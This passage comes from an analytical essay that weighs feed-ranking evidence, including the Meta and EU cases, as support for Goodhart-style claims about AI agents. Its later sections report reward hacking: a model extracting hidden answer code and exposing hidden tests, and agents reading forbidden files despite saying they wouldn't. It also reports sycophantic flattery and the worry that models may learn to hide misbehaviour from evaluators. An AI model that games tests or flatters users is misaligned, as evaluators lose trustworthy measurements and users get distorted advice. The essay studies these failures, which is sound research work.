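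The trial made some evidence public, including an internal document showing that 1.8% of teenagers used Instagram's "Take a Break" feature, which Instagram's head had promoted publicly (National Law Review, *Meta Settles Multistate Child Safety and Privacy Litigation*). The settlement relies more on defaults. NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) lists a two-hour daily limit and a block from midnight to 6 a.m. for users under 18, both of which only a parent can lift. A feed without personalized ranking is only optional, so few teenagers may choose it. In *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine* (2026), the Center for Digital Democracy, a campaign group, complains that the agreement leaves the business of capturing attention intact.

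### Liability and effect size

None of these decisions measures how much harm the platforms do on average, and a verdict for one person can't. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 teenagers would become depressed without an app and 105 do with it. A jury could correctly award damages to one of the additional five, and it could reach the same verdict for the same person if the app had raised the number to 150. Successful lawsuits are therefore compatible with small average effects.

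The harms also differ from the polarization that feed experiments mostly looked for. The plaintiffs complained of compulsive use, depression, poor body image and sexual exploitation, and the courts decided nothing about polarization. Someone could use a feed compulsively without changing how she feels about the other party. In Kleinberg's model of two selves, autoplay and infinite scroll would raise the chance that the next post draws in the impulsive self, whatever the posts are about. The cases give some support to the idea that researchers who measured political attitudes were looking for the wrong harm, but they don't add to the evidence that feeds changed those attitudes.

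### European proceedings

The European Union has gone further in challenging the ranking objective, but its findings are preliminary and have not yet established anything in law. Its Digital Services Act requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. In February 2026, the European Commission objected to TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalized recommendations (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*). In July, it made similar objections to Meta and asked for a recommender that is "less engagement-oriented" (*Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach*).

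Both documents state that the findings do not prejudge the outcome. The Commission based them on internal company data, a review of research and interviews with experts. They concern whether the companies properly assessed and mitigated risks, so the Commission could rule against Meta without estimating how many people its design harms. TikTok told Stokel-Walker that the February findings were "categorically false" (*The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, 2026). Meta replied that the Commission had overlooked the company's protections for teenagers (Duffy, *Facebook and Instagram’s ‘addictive design’ may violate European law, EU Commission finds*, 2026). Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) questions the legality of the Commission's findings against Meta.

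A second set of findings against TikTok, from 6 November 2026, concerns the ranker directly. The European Commission complains in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* that the more someone interacts with one kind of video, the more of it the feed recommends, including videos about sadness, isolation or body image. This resembles the "content rabbit hole" that Brown and colleagues found on YouTube, though the Commission is concerned about mental health, not politics.

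AFP's *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' design of For You feed* (2026) lists several remedies, including no longer using viewing time as a signal and relying more on what users explicitly say they want. YouTube had adopted watch time in 2012 to combat clickbait. If TikTok made the change only in the EU, researchers could survey users there and elsewhere before and after the change, and creators would have a reason to adapt because it would affect their whole European audience. But all 27 countries would change at the same time, so the effects of anything else that happened in Europe that year could be mistaken for effects of the ranker.

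## How strongly the example supports claims about AI agents

People who cite feeds in arguments about AI agents usually do so to support the general claim that a system which pursues a proxy hard enough will damage the goal that the proxy stands for. An agent is a program, now usually built on a language model, that carries out tasks by taking actions such as running code or opening files. The evidence from feeds gets weaker along the chain from a ranker's objective to harm to society, so an argument that relies on more of the chain has weaker support.

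| Link | Best study | Effect | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ranker raises engagement | Twitter's long-running chronological group, cited by Cunningham and colleagues | People without ranking saw about 38% fewer tweets a day | Firm |
| It selects content that departs from what users value | Milli and colleagues | People wanted the ranker's political tweets 0.18 SD less than chronological ones, but its tweets overall 0.06 SD more | Firm for political posts, mixed overall |
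| That content changes attitudes | Stray and colleagues | Altered rankers lowered affective polarization by 0.027 SD | Mixed |
| Society changes as a result | No experiment; the nearest evidence is Facebook's internal report of April 2019 | One Polish party's staff estimated that its negative posts rose from half to 80% | Untested |

The third row could have cited a study with a different result. Stray's experiment was the longest, but the independent experiment on X found a 0.12 SD shift in opinions and no change in affective polarization, and the Meta experiments detected neither kind of change. The fourth link would be uncertain even if the third were well established, because, as Stray and colleagues acknowledge, scholars disagree about whether affective polarization makes people more willing to accept undemocratic behaviour or political violence.

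### What a result is worth as evidence

A result supports a claim to the extent that it was more likely to turn up if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayesian statistics expresses this as a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(result | claim true) / P(result | claim false)

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

Odds of 2 to 1 are a probability of 67%, and a ratio of 1 leaves the odds where they were.

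Before any of the feed experiments, somebody might have given even odds to the claim that strong optimizers of a proxy usually damage the target, and expected one of three outcomes. The probabilities in this table are invented.

| What the experiments find | Chance if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the claim afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large harm to attitudes | 25% | 10% | 2.5 | 71% |
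| Small, mixed effects | 55% | 50% | 1.1 | 52% |
| No harm, or a benefit | 20% | 40% | 0.5 | 33% |

The middle row is roughly what happened, and it raises the probability from 50% to 52%. The ratio is close to 1 because a feed ranker seems to be a weak optimizer on any one visit, so one would expect it to do little harm whether strong optimizers are safe or do terrible damage. Readers can put in their own numbers, but the result changes little. A ratio of 0.9 gives 47%, and 1.2 gives 55%.

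The other two rows are a check against counting every result as support for the claim, which would be an arithmetical mistake. Anyone who would raise their confidence in the claim to 71% on finding large harm must lower it on some other result, which in this table is finding no harm.

The gap between engagement and stated preference is stronger evidence. Suppose the chance of finding such a gap is 80% if strong optimizers usually damage their targets, and 40% if they don't, since a company can also choose its weights badly for unrelated reasons. The likelihood ratio is then 2, which raises a 50% probability to 67%. That ratio may be too high, because the gap appeared among political tweets, while for tweets in general people slightly preferred what the ranker chose. Counting both findings might lower the ratio to 1.5 and the resulting probability to 60%.

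The small and mixed effects in the attitude experiments would be rather surprising if feeds had already made voters far more hostile to each other. For illustration, if such results had a 20% chance of appearing when that claim is true and a 60% chance when it is false (both numbers are invented), they would lower the claim's probability from 50% to 25%. The fall should be smaller if most of the hostility is system-wide. The results therefore count against Russell's account of what feeds have done, but barely affect the case for his warning about what a more intelligent algorithm would do.

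### Studies that share a platform

One can multiply likelihood ratios only if the studies are independent, and many of these aren't. Milli's 2023 survey and Epstein's 2024 survey both studied Twitter (by then X), and both found a gap between the ranker's output and something users had said. If the two were independent and each had a ratio of 2, together they would raise a probability of 50% to 80%. But once the first study had found a gap, the second was likely to find one too, whether or not the general claim about optimizers is true. If the chance of that second finding were 95% with the general claim true and 90% with it false, the second study would have a ratio of only 1.06, and the two together would raise the probability from 50% to 68%.

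The second study is still useful because it reduces the chance that the first is wrong, but it provides little evidence about optimizers other than X's.

The Meta experiments overlap even more. They took place during the same election and on the same two platforms, and several recruited participants in the same way. The emergency changes to Facebook's ranking could also have affected any that ran after election day. Efstratiou's study of which accounts X amplifies reused the feeds that Milli had collected. Brady's experiment on Bluesky is closer to an independent test because his team wrote its own ranker, though they modelled it on those of X and Meta.

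The strength of the example also depends on how it was chosen. Suppose ten large systems optimize proxies, and each has a 50% chance of a visible failure if the general claim is true and a 25% chance if it is false. A failure in a system that somebody picked in advance is twice as likely if the claim is true. But if writers look through all ten and report one that failed, their report is only 1.06 times as likely if the claim is true, because at least one failure was very likely either way (99.9% against 94.4%). This objection applies only partly to recommenders, because they are among the largest such systems ever built, and a person who wanted to test the claim would probably have picked them for that reason. But Tufekci noticed YouTube because its recommendations looked alarming, and the same is probably true of many people who repeated her claims.

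### Keeping, narrowing or dropping the example

El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe recommender systems as a "large-scale example of alignment problems", meaning problems in getting a system to pursue what people actually want, and they cite work that links the pursuit of clicks to misinformation, polarization and anger. Their reason for generalizing from this example is mathematical. They distinguish cases where optimizing a measure further merely stops helping from cases where it starts to do harm, and they suggest that the harmful kind may arise with essentially any algorithm that changes the environment it works in. On this view, the direction of a feed's error matters more than its size, because a stronger optimizer would make a larger error. Russell reasons similarly when he asks readers to imagine what a really intelligent algorithm could do.

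The direction of an effect under weak optimization doesn't establish its direction under strong optimization. In Gao's curve for language models, optimization helps before it harms, and harm that is present from the start may simply mean that the proxy was bad. In feeds, the effect also has opposite signs for political tweets and tweets in general.

Engagement rankers on Twitter and Bluesky both selected angrier political material than a chronological feed did, even though the rankers had different owners and different code. This consistent error is a fair basis for predicting how a stronger feed ranker would go wrong, but a much poorer one for predicting what a coding agent will do when its proxy is a set of software tests.

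Milli and colleagues come closest to the narrower position, that the example shows something about content and stated preferences and should not be taken as evidence of more. They are careful about the evidence even for that. Emotional posts get more engagement, but this could be because people choose to follow emotional accounts. A ranked feed is more emotional than a chronological one from the same accounts, but people might like those accounts best when they are emotional, and have no way to ask for that. So the researchers asked people about each tweet. They are just as cautious about extreme videos on YouTube, noting that people's own choices could explain much of that viewing.

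Narrowing the example makes it far more likely to be true. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the four links have probabilities of 95%, 85%, 50% and 40%, each assuming the earlier ones hold. An argument that needs only the first two links has an 81% chance of being right, and one that needs all four has a 16% chance.

The narrow version seems the most defensible of the three positions. It shows that a company with plenty of money, engineers and data can optimize a proxy for years and leave a measurable gap between what it shows people and what they say they want. The harm may seem minor, since Twitter showed people political tweets that they would slightly rather not have seen. Stated preference is also only a proxy for value. The example doesn't show a catastrophe, and an argument about catastrophe needs other support in any case.

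No prominent writer seems to have argued for dropping the example altogether, but the case for doing so is easy to make. Listeners who have read about the Meta experiments know that the evidence is disputed, so if they are told that algorithms wrecked democracy, they trust the rest of the argument less. When Russell's book appeared in 2019, there were few other examples from products in wide use. There are now good ones from language models, so dropping the disputed one would weaken the argument less than it would have then.

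Narrowing the example already removes the disputed part. The best objection is that people broaden it again when they retell it. Stanford HAI's article, for example, opened with a stronger claim than its study of 715 X users could support. People will probably keep overstating the example. That is a reason to state it carefully, but the same reason would apply to almost any popular example.

### Chatbots and agents whose targets are easier to measure

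The language-model case most like a feed is a GPT-4o update that OpenAI released in ChatGPT in April 2025 and withdrew within days. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The company trains its models by reinforcement learning, which scores each answer with several reward signals and makes the kinds of answer that score highly more likely. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the update's changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, combined to weaken the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

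An invented example shows how a useful signal can do this. A user asks about a weak business plan. The main signal scores a candid answer at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.5, while their chances of a thumbs-up are 60% and 85%. If a thumbs-up has a weight of 1, the candid answer wins by 1.40 to 1.35. If it has a weight of 2, the flattering answer wins by 2.2 to 2.0. Only the weight has changed, as when a different reply weight altered the order of Ana's posts.

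The update also got through OpenAI's checks in a way that resembles what happened at Facebook. The automated evaluations looked good, and people who tried the model in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy before release and went with the users' response, which it later called "the wrong call". In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That remedy is open to the same objection as judging feeds by retention.

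OpenAI's sycophantic model is good but incomplete evidence for Goodhart's law. Anybody can check whether an answer flatters a bad plan, which is much easier than assessing the health of a democracy. But OpenAI published no figures for how sycophantic the model became, and it says only that user feedback "likely" amplified the change. Several things changed at once, which makes the cause hard to isolate, as it is when a feed is switched to chronological order.

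The clearest numbers come from a case where the proxy is a test score. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the ability of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It uses a "50% time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day.

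METR found that Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it included code in its intermediate submissions that would reveal the hidden tests. The estimate of Sol's ability depended on how METR treated these attempts.

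| How METR counts an attempt that cheats | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure, its usual rule | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The last row is at least 24 times the first. The proxy is passing the tests by any means, and the target is doing the work as the task intended, so the same attempts measure both. One shouldn't take the factor of 24 literally, because the longest tasks take a person about a day and 270 hours is far outside the range they can measure. The first row may also be too low, since Sol might have honestly solved some of the tasks it cheated on. METR considers none of the three figures robust. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve the report, though METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

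*BAITBENCH* (2026) separates proxy and target more cleanly than the feed studies do. It gives agents machine-learning tasks whose public data contain a planted shortcut that is missing from the held-out data, which the agent doesn't see. For example, a column in the public data might reveal the answer. With invented numbers, an agent that uses the column might score 95% on the public data and 70% on the held-out data, while one that ignores it might score 80% and 79%. Comparing the two scores shows how much of an apparent gain was real. No feed study has an equally good check, because researchers can't look up a user's true interests afterwards.

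This advantage may not last. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, 2026) reported in November that the abilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

Feeds are limited evidence about AI agents because a ranker only selects content, while an agent can also act on whatever measures it. Sol's cheating is what Manheim and Garrabrant call causal Goodhart, whereas the evidence about feeds mostly concerns a ranker that picks the wrong posts and creators who adapt to it. So if the ratio is 2 for the general claim about optimizers, it should be lower for claims about agents that tamper with their tests.

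### Whether harm grows with optimization strength

If the weak-optimization explanation is right, a stronger ranker would do more harm. No published experiment has varied the strength of a feed ranker while holding its objective fixed, so the evidence from feeds is compatible with the explanation but does not confirm it.

People spent more time on X with Stray's rankers, which suggests that X's own ranker was a weak optimizer but isn't evidence that stronger optimization would have hurt anybody. Facebook's switch to "meaningful social interactions" changed the objective, so it doesn't test the effect of stronger optimization either. Stray and colleagues also mention a rival explanation for the null results, which is that misleading and untrustworthy content is rare in most people's feeds, so removing it can't change much. Such content might be just as rare with a stronger ranker.

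A platform or a determined research team could test this without altering anyone's feed. They could score the same few thousand posts with a crude predictor of engagement and a good one, using the same weights, then ask people to rate the top ten from each, much as Milli did with two feeds. If people liked the political posts ranked highly by the good predictor less than those ranked highly by the crude one, that would be the first direct sign that the predictor's strength matters. The test would not detect effects that build up over years.

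There is direct evidence for language models, including the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, who measured the problem in four domains and found that stronger optimization can raise the proxy while performance on the intended objective drops.

*CheatBench* tests agents in ten categories of work. Most of its tasks leave a clue to the answer nearby but make it clear that the agent should do the work itself. In one, the agent has to work out where a photograph was taken from what is visible in it. The image's metadata points to a file with the coordinates, and an agent that tries to read the file has cheated. Overall cheating scores for nine current agents ranged from 11.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9% for Grok 4.7.

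On matched tasks, the older models GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro cheated less than three newer ones. They found fewer of the clues and acted less often on those they found. The weak-optimization explanation would predict less cheating when models find fewer clues, because a system has to find a shortcut before it can take it. The lower rate of acting on clues is harder to interpret. It may reflect how developers trained the newer models, and ability isn't the same as optimization strength.

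Other results from Phan and colleagues show how much cheating depends on the set-up. They ran Muse Spark 1.3 in two harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and carries out its commands). Excluding sycophancy, which they tested separately, its cheating rate was 41.6% in its developer's harness and 96.6% in a general one. In a chess task, changing one sentence of the instructions cut cheating sharply. Telling agents not to cheat often helped but didn't reliably stop them. An agent's own stated intentions didn't reliably stop it either. In a protein-design task, after a checker had rejected several of its designs, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it shouldn't look at a colleague's submission, then opened the file with its next command.

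A newer comparison counts against the idea that gaming simply rises with ability. The security company Gray Swan tested agents in 25 scenarios for reward hacking, which means raising the score without doing the task. According to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, the rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. *CheatBench* had given an earlier version of Astra an overall score of 47%, but the two tests use different tasks, so the difference doesn't measure an improvement. Still, Opus 5.5 was far below Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, the other two models that appear in both tests, each time, which suggests that the tests measure something similar.

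UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* reports that the two companies' models took the top seven places. That looks more like a difference between developers than a difference in ability. Gray Swan says it pays for its public assessments itself and controls the conclusions. It also developed a dozen new safety tests with Nvidia, whose models were among the poorer performers.

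Low cheating rates may mean that OpenAI trained Astra not to cheat, or that Astra became better at recognizing tests. METR was somewhat reassured that Sol's misbehaviour was so easy to see, and wrote that it could become more worried about a later model that misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. Phan and colleagues similarly note that a low score on their benchmark shows only that an agent didn't take the opportunities they had planted.

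A developer could test whether strength itself is responsible by saving copies of one model at intervals during reinforcement learning and giving each copy the same tasks in the same harness. Tasks like those in *BAITBENCH* would suit this test because they score both the proxy and the target. If the two scores rose together and then diverged as training went on, that would be much stronger evidence than a comparison between products from different companies.

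### What recommenders still add

Language models now provide better evidence than feeds do on whether a system can score well on a proxy while failing at the target. Feeds are more useful for studying what happens around such a system once a company depends on it.

Feeds differ from tests of AI agents partly because of scale. In a benchmark, researchers plant a clue and wait for the agent to find it. On YouTube, uploaders invented clickbait themselves because millions of people were watching and the ranking rewarded it. Political parties told Facebook that they had changed their tone for similar reasons. A test with one agent and a folder of files has no uploaders or parties. Chatbots may well come to have equivalents, such as companies that write web pages to influence what an agent buys, and the history of feeds gives some idea of how quickly people adapt.

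Feeds also show how commercial incentives can hinder the correction of a known fault. By Stepanov's account, Zuckerberg was reluctant to extend a remedy for false content if it reduced engagement. El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe a smaller case in a footnote to their paper. They write that the paper stalled while one of them worked at Google because it mentioned YouTube, and that some reviewers would have accepted the same paragraph if it had been about other platforms. This is only their side. OpenAI released its GPT-4o update despite its testers' doubts, which shows that good user metrics can be just as persuasive in an AI company, though it quickly reversed the decision.

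The speed of that reversal is probably the biggest difference. OpenAI finished rolling out the sycophantic update on a Friday and had begun to remove it by Monday, whereas Facebook gave the angry reaction more weight than a like for about three years. Flattery that people laugh at in screenshots gets fixed in days, but a fault that nobody notices in a single conversation could last as long as Facebook's did. If a chatbot slowly made its users more dependent or more sure of themselves, researchers who began studying it five years later would face the same problems as the Meta experiments. To avoid some of these problems, an AI company could follow the example of Twitter, which kept a random 1% of users without ranking. The company could keep a small random group on an older or less personalized version from the start, and ask that group and its other users the same questions every year.
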